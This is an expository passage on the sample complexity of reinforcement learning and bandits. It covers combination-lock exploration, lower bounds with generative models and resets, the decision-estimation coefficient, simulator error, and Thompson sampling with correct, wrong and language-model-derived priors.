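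### The combination lock

How the learner explores can matter far more than whether it has a simulator. For example, a learner might have to open a lock with 20 positions and ten possible digits at each, entering one digit per step. A correct digit takes it to the next position, and a wrong one sends it to a dead end for the rest of the episode. It receives a reward only if all 20 digits are correct.

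An agent that enters random digits succeeds with probability 10⁻²⁰, so it needs 10²⁰ episodes on average, which would take about three million years at a million episodes per second. A systematic agent tries the digits at the first position until one works. It then starts every episode with the digits it has found and tries a new digit at the next position. It fails at most nine times per position, because after nine failures only one digit is left. It opens the lock within 181 episodes, in line with the rough estimate of 20 × 10 = 200, and needs 91 on average.

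| Positions | Random digits, average episodes | Systematic search, most episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10⁵ | 46 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 91 |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 181 |
| 40 | 10⁴⁰ | 361 |

A learner that changes its behaviour only after a reward does no better than the random one, since it will almost certainly never receive a reward. If a learner instead treats every untried action as if it led to the maximum reward, it searches systematically without special instructions, returning to the furthest position it has reached because the untried actions are there.

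The systematic search works because the agent can see its state and so knows at once when a digit is wrong. One failure then rules out every code that begins with the digits entered so far. If the agent saw nothing until the end, each failure would rule out only one code. The lock would then be a bandit with 10²⁰ arms, and no strategy could open it in fewer than about 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average.

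With a generative model, the learner could find the code in at most 180 transitions. The online learner may need 181 full episodes, or 3,620 transitions. The generative model therefore reduces the data needed by a factor of about 20, the length of the horizon, while systematic search reduces it by a factor of about 10¹⁸ compared with random play. Both searches need far less data than the general bound because the lock has no noise, so one attempt at a digit shows whether it is right.

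### Worlds that cannot be reset

Episodes limit the damage from a mistake because the agent returns to the start within H steps. Many real systems have no reset, so an agent that ends up in a bad state has to find its own way out. The diameter D measures how hard that can be, and is defined as the expected travel time between the two states that are furthest apart, under the fastest policy.

Darwiche Domingues and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Jaksch, Ortner and Auer that the worst-case regret after T steps is at least of order √(DSAT). The bandit bound roughly explains why. If a wrong choice can leave the agent in a bad state for about D steps, T steps contain only about T/D separate trials, each worth up to D units of reward. A bandit with SA arms then has regret of order D × √(SA × T/D), which equals √(DSAT). In episodic worlds, the horizon H plays a similar role to D, because the agent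 can get from any reachable state to any other within about 2H steps.

With 1,000 states, ten actions and a diameter of 100, the bound for a billion steps is about 32 million units of reward, ignoring constants, or 3% of the most the agent could earn. If the diameter is 10,000, the bound rises to 32%. In both cases, the loss per step keeps falling as the agent learns.

If some states have no way out, the diameter is infinite, and the loss per step may never fall. Suppose an agent can press a red button or a green button, and receives a reward of 1/2 per step while it waits. One button leads permanently to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other to a state that gives none. Two possible worlds differ only in which button is the good one, and the agent's observations are the same in both until it presses a button.

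Each step of waiting loses half a unit compared with pressing the right button immediately. Whichever button the agent presses is right in one world and wrong in the other, so from then on it also loses half a unit per step, averaged over the two worlds. Every strategy therefore has an average regret of exactly T/2, and a regret of at least T/2 in one of the worlds. This includes never pressing a button. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because the agent can't tell the two worlds apart until it has made the irreversible choice.

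A generative model removes the problem, since a single query shows where the red button leads without sending the agent there. The earlier comparison counted only samples, so it left out this advantage. Querying a simulator loses the agent no reward, but an agent that explores online can lose all the reward it would have earned later.

A safe but unreliable test is almost as good. Suppose that on each step while it waits, the agent can also run a test that identifies the right button 70% of the time, with independent errors. It keeps testing until one button has 17 more results in its favor than the other, then presses that button. This takes about 43 steps on average, and the chance of a wrong choice is less than one in a million. Over a million steps, the expected regret falls from 500,000 units to about 22.

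## Large worlds and what a simulator is worth

The bounds for small worlds grow with the number of states, which makes them useless for a robot with a camera. Even a 20 × 20 pixel black-and-white image has more than 10¹²⁰ possible values, so the robot may never see the same image twice. It has to generalise, using experience with some images to act on others.

The usual approach is function approximation, in which the learner fits a formula from a family chosen in advance. The formula often estimates the optimal action value Q*(s, a), which is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. A learner that knows Q* can act optimally just by choosing the action with the highest value in each state.

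In the simplest version, the learner knows d numerical features of every state and action, written φ(s, a), and Q* is a weighted sum of them:

Q*(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ⟩,

where θ is a list of d unknown weights and the angle brackets denote the inner product. If the learner could observe Q* exactly at d well-chosen points, it would have d equations for d unknowns and could work out the value of every action in every state. Noise would raise the number of observations only moderately. Researchers therefore hoped that the cost of learning would depend on d and the horizon H, however many states there were.

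### How the hope fails

The learner doesn't observe Q*. It sees a reward and the next state, and to get a sample of Q* it would have to act optimally for the rest of the episode, which it doesn't yet know how to do. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, prove that in the worst case any method needs at least

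min(e^Ω(d), Ω(2^H)) queries,

where Ω means "at least a constant times". This holds even with a generative model, and even if the learner only has to find a good first action.

The proof uses a problem in which one high-value action is hidden among exponentially many others. A d-dimensional space can hold only d directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many at nearly right angles. For any small γ, there are about exp(γ²d/8) unit vectors whose pairwise inner products lie between −γ and γ. With d = 10,000 and γ = 1/6, that is about 10¹⁵ vectors. Suppose each action has one of these vectors as its features, and θ equals the vector of one secret action. The secret action then has a value of 1, while every other action's value is within γ of zero.

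A learner could still work out the secret action from the small values of the other actions, since each value gives an equation for θ. The construction therefore hides these values in noise. Apart from the secret action, only the last step gives any reward, and the random rewards there hardly depend on θ. The differences in value grow at each step back towards the start, and at the first step the secret action's value exceeds every other action's by at least 1/4. A learner can find the secret action only by trying a large share of the actions or by taking exponentially many measurements at the last step.

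This world has exponentially many actions, but the difficulty doesn't depend on that. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) proves a similar bound with on the order of min(d^(1/4), √H) actions, where planning requires at least 2 to a power of that same order in queries. Ignoring constants, d = 10,000 and H = 100 give ten actions and only about a thousand queries, so the bound, though exponential, is weak for problems of this size.

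### A gap that helps only with a simulator

In the first construction, the best action at the last step is better than the others by an exponentially small amount. One remedy is to assume that the best action always beats the second-best by a fixed gap. This assumption makes the problem easy for a learner with a generative model. The learner starts at the last step, samples a well-spread set of states and actions, and estimates the weights. Once its value estimates are off by less than half the gap, it knows the best action in every state at that step. It can then sample the step before and finish each episode optimally, which gives it unbiased samples of Q*. It repeats this back to the first step, using a total number of samples polynomial in d, H and the inverse of the gap.

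With online exploration, the cost stays exponential, as Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, prove. Their hard world uses m nearly perpendicular vectors v(1), …, v(m), with γ = 1/6 and m about exp(d/288). It has m ordinary states, a game-over state and m actions, one of which, a*, is secret. For state i and action j, let p(i, j) = ⟨v(i), v(j)⟩ + 1/3, which lies between 1/6 and 1/2. In state i, before the last step, the rules are:

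- An ordinary action j costs p(i, j)/3. It moves the agent to state j with probability p(i, j) and otherwise ends the game.
- The action with the same number as the state pays 1/8 and ends the game.
- The secret action pays p(i, a*) and ends the game, unless the agent is in state a*, where the previous rule applies.

The cost of an ordinary action makes the values linear. An agent that reaches state j can take the secret action there and collect ⟨v(j), v(a*)⟩ + 1/3. Moving from i to j is therefore worth

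−p(i, j)/3 + p(i, j) × (⟨v(j), v(a*)⟩ + 1/3) = p(i, j) × ⟨v(j), v(a*)⟩.

The thirds cancel, which leaves the inner product of a known vector, p(i, j)·v(j), with the unknown vector v(a*). The value of the secret action fits the same formula, and one extra feature handles the action with value 1/8. The gap between the best action and the others is also at least a constant, 1/24, because the secret action has value at least 1/6 and the alternatives have value 1/8 or at most 1/12.

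Until the agent takes the secret action, nothing it sees before the last step depends on which action is secret. The rewards at the last step equal the linear values and would reveal the secret action, but the agent survives each step with a probability of at most 1/2. With d = 10,000 and H = 50, there are about 10¹⁵ actions, and an episode has at most a 1 in 560 trillion chance of reaching the last step. The agent takes at most two actions per episode on average. For a typical choice of secret action, a trillion episodes therefore give the agent less than a 1% chance of learning anything about it.

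With a generative model, the agent can query the last step's rewards directly. These rewards contain no noise, so at most 10,000 well-chosen queries determine v(a*) exactly. The generative model makes an otherwise impossible task easy here, although in small worlds it doesn't improve the order of the worst-case bound.

Hard-to-reach states are only part of the difficulty. Wang and colleagues modify the world so that the secret action leads to a place from which the agent can get to every state, but the agent still has to find that action first.

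### Between online exploration and a generative model

Many simulators fall between these extremes. A video-game emulator, for example, can save a position and reload it later, but it may be unable to produce a valid position that the player has never reached. A simulator with this limit is called a local simulator.

Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024), in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, show what a learner can achieve by returning to states it has visited. Their learner starts with a set of candidate value functions, not necessarily linear, that includes Q*. The world must have a small coverability C, meaning that at each step there is a distribution over state-action pairs for which no policy reaches any pair with more than C times the probability the distribution assigns it. The learner doesn't need to know this distribution. If a robot's camera images all come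 from five hidden situations and the robot has two actions, C is at most ten.

Resets help because they let the learner repeat an action in the same state. Suppose an action leads to a next state worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. The correct candidate gives the action a value of 0.5, but its squared error against a single outcome is always 0.25. A wrong candidate that also gives the action 0.5, but values both next states at 0.4, has a squared error of only 0.01, so it looks better. If the learner returns to the state 100 times and averages the outcomes, the correct candidate's squared error falls to about 0.0025, while the wrong one's stays at 0.01.

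The resulting number of samples is of order H⁵C² × log(N/δ)/ε⁴ for N candidates, up to further logarithmic factors. This is polynomial, but for ten steps, C = 10, a logarithm of 100 and ε = 0.5, it comes to 16 billion samples, ignoring constants. Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture that online exploration can't succeed with polynomially many samples under the same assumptions. They also cite some practical evidence for resets. Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to earlier positions, beat the best agents trained by online exploration on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game that requires systematic search.

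A developer may have only a set of candidate policies, such as all those that a certain neural network can represent. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, prove that neither returning to visited states nor a generative model is then enough. Their hard world is a combination lock that shows a different image every time the agent arrives at a position. The agent therefore can't tell whether its last digit was right, whereas in an ordinary lock it recognises where it is and can find the combination quickly by systematic search.

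A generative model doesn't help because the learner has to choose an image to start from. At each step, 2^H images belong to the correct position and 2^(2H) to the dead end. For H = 40, a randomly chosen image comes from the correct position about once in a trillion tries. The theorem covers deterministic learners that return one of the candidate policies. It doesn't contradict the result for value functions, because if a set of value functions covered all these locks, the logarithm of its size would be exponential in H.

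Another kind of access lets the learner start from states drawn from a fixed distribution that covers the states a policy might visit. For example, a driving simulator could start each run in a random traffic situation. A classical algorithm then learns what to do at the last step and works backwards. It needs polynomially many samples if the set of policies is complete, meaning that for any policy followed later in the episode, the set contains one that makes the best choices at the current step.

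Without completeness, the learner can need exponentially many samples, because the distribution of starting states may include states that the agent never reaches. In one version of the lock, a quarter of the starting states are correct positions, a quarter are decoys where the final reward is reversed, and half are dead ends that give a reward of 1 half the time. The right code always succeeds from the correct positions and always fails from the decoys, so averaged over all starting states it earns the reward half the time, the same as every wrong code. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) lists as an open question whether exponentially many samples can still be needed when the policy set contains the best policy but isn't complete.

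A learner with both kinds of reset can tell the decoys apart. It returns to the same final image, tries each action several times to find which one gives a reward, and then works backwards. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed is polynomial when a few hidden states generate all the images and the reset distribution covers every possible next state well. Their algorithm builds a small artificial world in which every candidate policy gets nearly the same total reward as in the real one.

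| Access | Where the learner can start | Cost with only a set of policies |
|---|---|---|
| Online exploration | The usual start | Can be exponential |
| Local simulator | Any state already visited | Can be exponential |
| Generative model | Any state it can name | Can be exponential |
| Reset distribution | Random states from a fixed distribution | Polynomial if the set is complete, otherwise can be exponential |
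| Local simulator and reset distribution | Both of the above | Polynomial with few hidden states |

### A general measure of difficulty

Each of these results needed its own construction. In *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021) propose one quantity, the decision-estimation coefficient, that covers bandits, small worlds and large ones. They intend it to do for interactive learning what the VC dimension does for learning from labelled examples.

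The coefficient is the value of a game. The learner has a guess M̄ about how the world works and chooses a probability distribution p over decisions π. An opponent then chooses the true world M from the class of possible worlds. For a parameter γ, unrelated to the one above, the coefficient is

min over p of max over M of E[ regret of π in M − γ × D²(M(π), M̄(π)) ],

where D² is the squared Hellinger distance between what the learner would observe in M and in M̄. A decision can therefore lose reward and still be worthwhile if it shows that the guess is wrong. The coefficient is large when the opponent can find a world in which the learner loses a lot and learns little. *Risk level dependent Minimax Quantile lower bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* (2025) describes this as the existence of many models that are far apart in loss but hard to distinguish with the data the learner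 can collect. The two-point method exploits the same situation.

For a bandit with K arms, the coefficient is of order K/γ. The regret over T rounds is roughly at least max(γ, KT/γ), minimized over γ. The minimum is at γ = √(KT), where the two terms are equal, and this gives the familiar bound of order √(KT).

In a haystack problem with K actions, only one action gives a reward, which is always 1. Suppose the learner guesses that no action gives a reward. However it spreads its choices, it plays some action with probability at most 1/K. If that action is the good one, the learner loses almost 1 per round and rarely sees anything that contradicts its guess. The coefficient is at least 1 − (1 + 2γ)/K, so it stays close to 1 until γ is comparable to K, and the learner misses nearly all the available reward for order K rounds. For worlds where only Q* is linear, Foster and colleagues obtain a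 bound of order 2^d, which falls to order d if the world is also deterministic.

The coefficient doesn't always give the exact answer. For bandits with linear rewards, it gives √(dT), but the true order is d√T. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and Han, 2023) defines a sharper version that limits how much the learner's observations can differ from its guess. This limit is about √(1/T) in the lower bound and about √(log N/T) in the upper bound, where N is the number of possible worlds. With a million possible worlds, the second limit is 3.7 times the first. The gap arises because the learner must estimate which world is the true one, and closing it remains an open problem.

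### Large worlds that can be learned

The exponential lower bounds apply to the worst world in a class, and with several kinds of structure a learner needs only polynomially many samples. The bounds are therefore consistent with the fact that neural networks have learned to play video games from raw pixels and to control robots.

Determinism is one sufficient condition. If Q* is linear and neither transitions nor rewards are random, each episode that turns out worse than predicted rules out at least one dimension of possible weights, so the agent can play badly in at most d episodes, however many states there are. Another sufficient condition is that the transition probabilities are linear in the features, which lets the learner work backwards without its errors growing exponentially. It is also enough for the features to describe the value of every policy, not just the best one.

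Wang and colleagues give two further conditions, each of which makes efficient learning possible when combined with a constant gap. The first is that a policy's losses can't be concentrated in a few rare states. The second, called hypercontractivity, is that no combination of features can be almost always negligible but occasionally huge. Bell-curve distributions satisfy this second condition. The leaking world violates both, because some policies have losses or feature values that matter only in the exponentially rare episodes that last to the end.

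Having few actions can also help. If the features give the value of each state under optimal play, an algorithm by Weisz, Szepesvári and György needs a number of simulator queries polynomial in (dH/δ)^A, where A is the number of actions and δ here is the permitted loss. With d = 100, H = 10 and δ = 0.1, this expression is 10⁸ for two actions and 10⁴⁰ for ten.

Few real problems satisfy any of these conditions exactly. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls the assumption that the learner's formulas can represent the truth fragile and says that it rarely holds in practice. How much a small error matters depends on the accuracy required. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári report that if d features capture the value of every policy to within ε, finding a policy within order √d × ε of the best takes polynomially many samples, while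 finding one within order ε can take exponentially many. With 100 features and an error of 0.01, ignoring constants, getting within 0.1 of the best is feasible, but getting within 0.01 may not be.

Practical success therefore suggests that many real problems have helpful structure, but it is weaker evidence about how much data learning requires in the physical world, because many of the best-known successes, in Go, Atari games and robot control, relied on simulators. Even so, Foster, Golowich and Han note that leading algorithms often need millions of rounds to reach human-level performance.

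### Where the simulator comes from

Some fields have a simulator built into the problem. A chess program can set up any position, a computer can save and restore the state of a running program, and a proof checker can return to any unfinished proof. These simulators are exact, most of them are deterministic, and using them requires no new data about the world.

An exact simulator covers only what its rules define. Running a program shows what it outputs, but not whether its users will like the result.

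For a robot's grip or a chemical reaction, somebody has to build the simulator from physical theory and measurements, or train it on data, and it will contain errors. Suppose that at every step, the simulator's probabilities differ from the true ones by at most η in total. A simulated episode can then be matched with a real one so that they have diverged before step h with probability at most (h − 1)η. With rewards between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's total reward is therefore at most

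η × H(H − 1)/2.

With η = 0.1% and H = 100, this is about five units out of a possible 100. Reducing it to one unit requires an η of about 0.02%. By the two-point method, telling a fair coin from one that is off by 0.02 percentage points takes at least 20 million flips at 5% error. Learning usually needs less precision than this worst case suggests, because random errors in different states partly cancel. But a systematic error, such as a wrong value for friction, recurs at every step.

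Searching for the best policy makes these errors worse, because the search favours policies whose value the simulator overestimates. Suppose 1,000 policies are all truly worth 50 units, and the simulator's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of one unit. The highest estimate will be about 53 on average, although the policy that received it is no better than the rest.

Running the simulator for longer doesn't fix this, because training in a learned simulator adds no information about the world until new measurements arrive. The simulator can still save many real trials by working out the consequences of the existing data.

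A developer can also use the simulator to draw up a shortlist of policies and then test them in the real world. If the total reward per episode has a standard deviation of ten units, about 7,900 real episodes are enough to estimate the average reward of ten policies to within one unit each, with 95% confidence in all ten estimates. Many robots can run that many episodes, but the tests find a good policy only if the simulator was accurate enough to put one on the shortlist.

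## What prior knowledge saves

Learners usually know something about their options before they gather data. A doctor choosing a dose knows how earlier patients responded, and an AI system that has read the chemical literature can guess which of a thousand compounds to test first. Minimax bounds leave out this knowledge, while Bayesian theory includes it as a prior, a probability distribution over how good each option might be, which also determines how likely each one is to be the best.

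The usual measure of success is Bayesian regret, the average regret over problems drawn from the prior. A popular strategy for keeping it low is Thompson sampling, which the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses to choose which version to test. Thompson proposed it in 1933 for clinical trials. In each round, the learner draws one possible world from its current beliefs and plays the arm that would be best in that world. If its current beliefs give arm A a 70% chance of being best, it plays A with 70% probability.

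### How uncertainty limits regret

The entropy of the learner's belief about which arm is best measures how much the learner still has to find out. If pₐ is the probability the learner gives to arm a being the best, the entropy is the sum of pₐ × ln(1/pₐ) over all arms, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It is ln K when all K arms are equally likely to be the best and zero when the learner is certain.

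Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, link regret to entropy through the information ratio. For a single round, this is

Γ = (expected regret)² / (information gained about the best arm),

where the information gained is the expected fall in entropy. A small Γ means that the learner loses a lot only in rounds where it also learns a lot.

Suppose that Γ never exceeds some fixed value. The regret in each round is then at most √(Γ × information gained). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of these square roots over T rounds is at most √(Γ × T × total information gained). The expected total can't exceed the initial entropy, because entropy never falls below zero. Therefore

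Bayesian regret ≤ √(Γ × entropy × T).

With Thompson sampling, Γ is at most K/2 for K arms with rewards between 0 and 1. Let gₐ be how much the learner's estimate of arm a's reward would rise if it learned that a is best. The learner plays a with probability pₐ, which is also its current probability that a is best, so its expected regret in the round is the sum of pₐgₐ. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the square of this sum is at most K times the sum of pₐ²gₐ². Pinsker's inequality limits gₐ² to half the KL divergence between the learner's prediction of a's result given that a is best and its current prediction. The information gained is the average of such divergences over every pairing of a played arm with a possible best arm. The pairing of a with itself has probability pₐ², and these pairings contribute only part of the average, so the squared regret is at most K/2 times the information gained.

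A trial can reveal more if the arms have something in common. Γ is at most d/2 when rewards are a weighted sum of d known features, and at most 1/2 when every trial shows the reward each arm would have given. The table gives the resulting guarantees for 1,000 arms and 100,000 trials.

| What a trial reveals | Γ at most | Regret at most, uniform prior (6.9 nats) | Regret at most, one nat of uncertainty |
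|---|---|---|---|
| The reward of the arm played | 500 | 18,600 | 7,100 |
| A weighted sum of ten features | 5 | 1,860 | 710 |
| The reward of every arm | 1/2 | 590 | 220 |

In this theory, ruling arms out lowers a learner's regret guarantee much more than making them unlikely does. With 1,000 arms, a learner that gives one arm a 90% chance of being the best and spreads the rest evenly has about one nat of uncertainty. A learner that has narrowed the choice to three equally likely arms has about the same uncertainty, but it can ignore the other 997 and treat the problem as a three-armed bandit, which lowers its guarantee from 7,100 to about 410.

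All these figures are upper bounds on what Thompson sampling loses on average, and they don't show that a learner has to lose anything close to that much. The entropy can also overstate how much a learner needs to learn. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) points out that when actions are similar, a rough idea of the best one is enough for low regret. Adding thousands of nearly identical actions raises the entropy without making the task much harder.

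### What a Bayesian learner cannot avoid

Some priors do not help the learner. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that, under technical conditions, Bayesian regret under the least helpful prior equals minimax regret. Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, state that the earlier minimax lower bound of √(KT)/20 also holds for Bayesian regret under some prior. In the example above, this bound is 500 units, far below the guarantee of 18,600.

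Under ordinary priors, the lower bound on regret is much smaller than in the worst case. Lai showed in 1987 that if the prior spreads each arm's quality smoothly over a range, Bayesian regret grows at least in proportion to (ln T)². *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) gives a proof with the exact constant, which depends on how likely near-ties for the best arm are under the prior. For two coins whose success rates are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the bound is about (ln T)²/6. That is 22 units after 100,000 trials and 72 after a billion, when the worst-case bound for two arms is about 2,200.

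The logarithm is squared because the regret is averaged over the possible gaps Δ between the arms. For a given gap, regret is of order ln T/Δ, and averaging 1/Δ over all the gaps large enough to detect contributes a second logarithm. A smooth prior makes the worst-case gap, near 1/√T, very unlikely. Lai's lower bound holds only in the limit of long runs. *Finite-Time Logarithmic Bayes Regret Upper Bounds* (2023) proves a matching upper bound for runs of any length but notes that no lower bound of this kind exists for them.

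Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues (2024), in *On Bits and Bandits*, put a price on information directly. If a learner gathers at most R bits about the best of K arms, from its own trials or any other source, its worst-case Bayesian regret is at least of order

√(KT × log K / R).

A learner with a quarter of the information therefore has a lower bound twice as high, and with no information the regret grows in proportion to T. A lower bound of order √(KT × entropy / log K) also holds for learners that gather some minimum amount of information, including any that eventually find the best arm.

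This bound has the same form as Russo and Van Roy's upper bound but is smaller by a factor of √(log K). For 1,000 arms, that factor is about 2.6, which is also the ratio between the guarantees for 6.9 nats and one nat. Even ignoring constants, the general bounds therefore don't determine whether the better prior reduces regret by a factor of 2.6 or hardly at all. That depends on the rest of the prior, such as how large the gaps between arms are likely to be.

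In some problems the saving is a fixed amount. Zhu, Duchi and Van Roy (2026), in *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit*, study rewards that depend on d unknown weights with a bell-curve prior. Up to logarithmic factors, Thompson sampling's regret is at most of order

σd√T + dr√V,

where σ is the noise, r the largest size of an action and V the total variance of the prior. Earlier bounds multiplied the prior's spread by √T, but here it adds only a one-off cost, and a lower bound indicates that no algorithm can avoid this cost.

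For example, take ten weights, σ = r = 1 and a prior with a standard deviation of 100 for each weight. Ignoring constants, both terms are about 3,160 after 100,000 trials. A prior with a standard deviation of 1 reduces the second term to 32, which nearly halves the total. After ten million trials the first term is 31,600, and the sharper prior lowers the total by only 9%.

### Choosing trials for what they reveal

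Thompson sampling plays only actions that might be optimal, which is a serious weakness when the most informative action is known to be suboptimal. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, give an example with K ordinary actions, one of which always pays 1 while the others pay nothing. An extra action pays 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the good action, so a single play reveals θ even though the action never pays more than a half.

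With 1,000 ordinary actions, a learner using Thompson sampling never tries the extra action and plays about 500 useless actions on average before finding the right one. In each round, information-directed sampling chooses the mixture of actions with the smallest information ratio. In the first round, the ratio is about 126 for Thompson sampling and 0.14 for the extra action, so a learner using information-directed sampling plays the extra action once, loses less than one unit, and plays the right action from then on.

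The same thing can happen without a special action. Suppose a learner can mix any of 1,024 ingredients, only one of which works, and the reward is that ingredient's share of the mixture. The best action is to use the working ingredient alone, so Thompson sampling tests ingredients one at a time. Information-directed sampling mixes half of the remaining candidates each round and identifies the right one in ten rounds.

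An action with low regret can also teach the learner nothing. Suppose one arm is known to pay out 50% of the time, and a new arm has a 20% chance of paying out 75% of the time and an 80% chance of paying out 25% of the time. The known arm looks better at first, but playing it doesn't change the learner's beliefs. A learner that always makes the same choice given the same beliefs will therefore play the known arm forever after playing it once.

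The knowledge gradient, which values a trial by how much it would improve the next decision, fails in this way. One success with the new arm would raise the chance that it is good to only 43%, not enough to make it the better choice, so the method never tries it and loses an average of 5,000 units over 100,000 rounds. Thompson sampling avoids this failure here because it randomises, trying the new arm in a fifth of the early rounds. Information-directed sampling also avoids it because it can randomise too.

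Information-directed sampling counts only information about which action is best. Russo and Van Roy show that a variant that counts every kind of information can keep recommending poor products to a customer whose favourite is already known, to learn how the customer ranks the others. Information-directed sampling never has a larger information ratio than Thompson sampling, so the same regret guarantees apply. It also did better in simulations of ordinary bandits. Its main drawback is that the ratio can be hard to compute.

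### When the prior is wrong

The guarantees so far assume that the learner's prior is right. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, ask what happens if it isn't. Let ε be the total variation distance between the true prior and the one the learner uses, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If average rewards lie between 0 and 1, Thompson sampling over H rounds earns at most

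2H²ε

less with the wrong prior than with the right one. One factor of H arises because every round is an opportunity for the wrong beliefs to change the learner's choice, and the other because a changed choice can affect the rewards of all later rounds. Over 100 rounds, an ε of 0.01% loses at most two units, but an ε of 0.5% could lose all 100. When there are far more arms than rounds and ε is small enough, some pairs of priors produce about a quarter of the maximum loss, so no proof can remove the H².

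Simchowitz and colleagues compare a wrong prior only with the right one. The two arms above show that a wrong prior can also be worse than none. Suppose the new arm is the good kind. A learner that starts with no prior knowledge, at 50%, loses fewer than ten units on average over 100,000 rounds of Thompson sampling. A learner that starts with a 99.999% probability that the arm is bad tries it about once in 100,000 rounds. It has a 37% chance of never trying it, in which case it loses 25,000 units.

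This learner will eventually find the better arm because it gives the truth some probability, but a learner that gives the truth no probability may never find it. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) classifies how Thompson sampling behaves with two arms when the learner's model is wrong. In the self-confirming case, playing either arm produces results that strengthen the learner's belief in that arm, so the arm it settles on depends on early luck.

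A wrong prior does less damage if playing the wrong option exposes the mistake. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (Shufaro, Benor and Mannor, 2026) proves a lower bound for this case and applies it to choosing among eight doses of fluorouracil, a chemotherapy drug. Suppose the prior gives 80% probability to a dose that is wrong for this patient, and each wrong dose loses 0.2 units. Identifying the right dose with 99% confidence then takes at least about 30 treatment cycles at wrong doses, compared with about 20 if the prior favors no dose. Raising the probability on the wrong dose from 80% to 99.9% adds only about 17 more cycles, because the bound grows with the logarithm of the odds.

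However, ten cycles matter a great deal to a patient. The treatment in the paper's example lasts 12 cycles, and reaching even 90% confidence would take at least 15 cycles at wrong doses.

### Models as priors

A wrong prior may still be much better than none in practice. Shufaro and colleagues also simulated the dosing problem with a prior built from a simplified model of how the body processes the drug. Regret was 1.85 times lower with this prior than without it, and 1.79 times lower than with the standard method of setting the dose by body surface area. It stayed lower than under either alternative for every calibration error they tested. Their theory gives a similar figure. Eight equally likely doses have an entropy of 2.08 nats, and a blood measurement taken before the trial can supply at most 0.77 of them. The remaining 1.31 nats correspond to a reduction in the number of cycles by a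 factor of about 1.6, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

Such a model can identify the best dose without predicting outcomes accurately. If it overestimates the outcome of every dose by the same amount, the best dose still ranks first, whereas small errors that differ between doses can put the top two in the wrong order.

Language models can supply priors for options described in words. Lee and Kang (2026), in *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation*, tried this at Naver Webtoon, a platform for online comics. Each arm is a reader's comment that could attract others to a comic, and a new comment has no record of responses. A language model extracts signals from the comment's text, and the system turns them into a prior for Thompson sampling, which it then updates separately for each gender and age group. The priors helped most when feedback was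 sparse, and the gains were largest after a little evidence had come in. Different prior designs affected different stages between seeing a comment and reading the comic.

The benefit of a prior fades because its share of the evidence shrinks as real views accumulate. A prior equivalent to 20 views makes up half of the evidence after 20 real views and about 1% after 2,000.

A learner can also consult a larger model during the task. In an experiment in *On Bits and Bandits*, a small language model, Gemma 2B, answered 200 multiple-choice questions and could pass some to a larger model, with a penalty of 0.1 points each. The small model alone had a regret of 67. Passing on half of the questions at random reduced this to 44.5, and choosing them by their estimated information gain in bits reduced it to 38. Passing on every question gave the lowest regret, 22, so the estimate was useful only because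 consultations were limited.

Another approach trains a sequence model, which predicts the next item in a series as language models do, to generate the outcomes the learner hasn't seen. The learner then acts as if the generated outcomes were real. According to *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025), the guarantee for this method includes a per-round penalty for the model's imperfection, and this penalty does not shrink as the run gets longer. The paper cites a proof that, for ordinary bandits, a penalty that scales with the square root of the model's excess prediction loss is in general unavoidable. Halving the penalty therefore requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter.

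### Where the information came from

An informative and correct prior has to come from somewhere. Suppose one of 1,000 arms succeeds 55% of the time and the others 50%. With a uniform prior, the first trial provides about five millionths of a nat of information about which arm is best. By the earlier bound for choosing among several candidates, a tester without a prior needs at least about 420,000 trials to identify the best arm with 95% confidence. If a learner's prior already points to the right arm because of earlier trials like these, the learner doesn't have to repeat them, but someone had to run them.

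Simchowitz and colleagues calculate how many earlier tasks are enough to learn a prior. They consider K arms that each succeed or fail, with independent success rates from a standard family of distributions. With probability 1 − δ, the learned prior is within ε of the true one after on the order of K² × log(K/δ)/ε² tasks. With six arms and ten rounds per task, keeping the loss from a wrong prior below one unit requires an ε of 0.5%. Ignoring constants, that takes about seven million tasks at δ = 5%.

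This number is sufficient but not necessary, and the experiments needed far fewer. In simulated tasks with six arms and ten rounds, a learner that had explored for 5,000 tasks did about as well as one given the true prior, not counting the reward it lost while exploring. It had learned the arms' average rewards and how the rewards were correlated. A learner that estimated only the averages levelled off at a much lower reward.

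The learner can spread this earlier loss over many later tasks. If 5,000 exploratory tasks each lose two units and the resulting prior saves half a unit per task, the learner recovers the loss after 20,000 more tasks. One training run of a language model can supply priors for any number of decisions, which spreads the loss much further. The saving lasts only while new tasks resemble the old ones. Shufaro and colleagues show that a small shift in the population can remove half the information in a prior that is sensitive to such changes.

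## Tuning hyperparameters by trial

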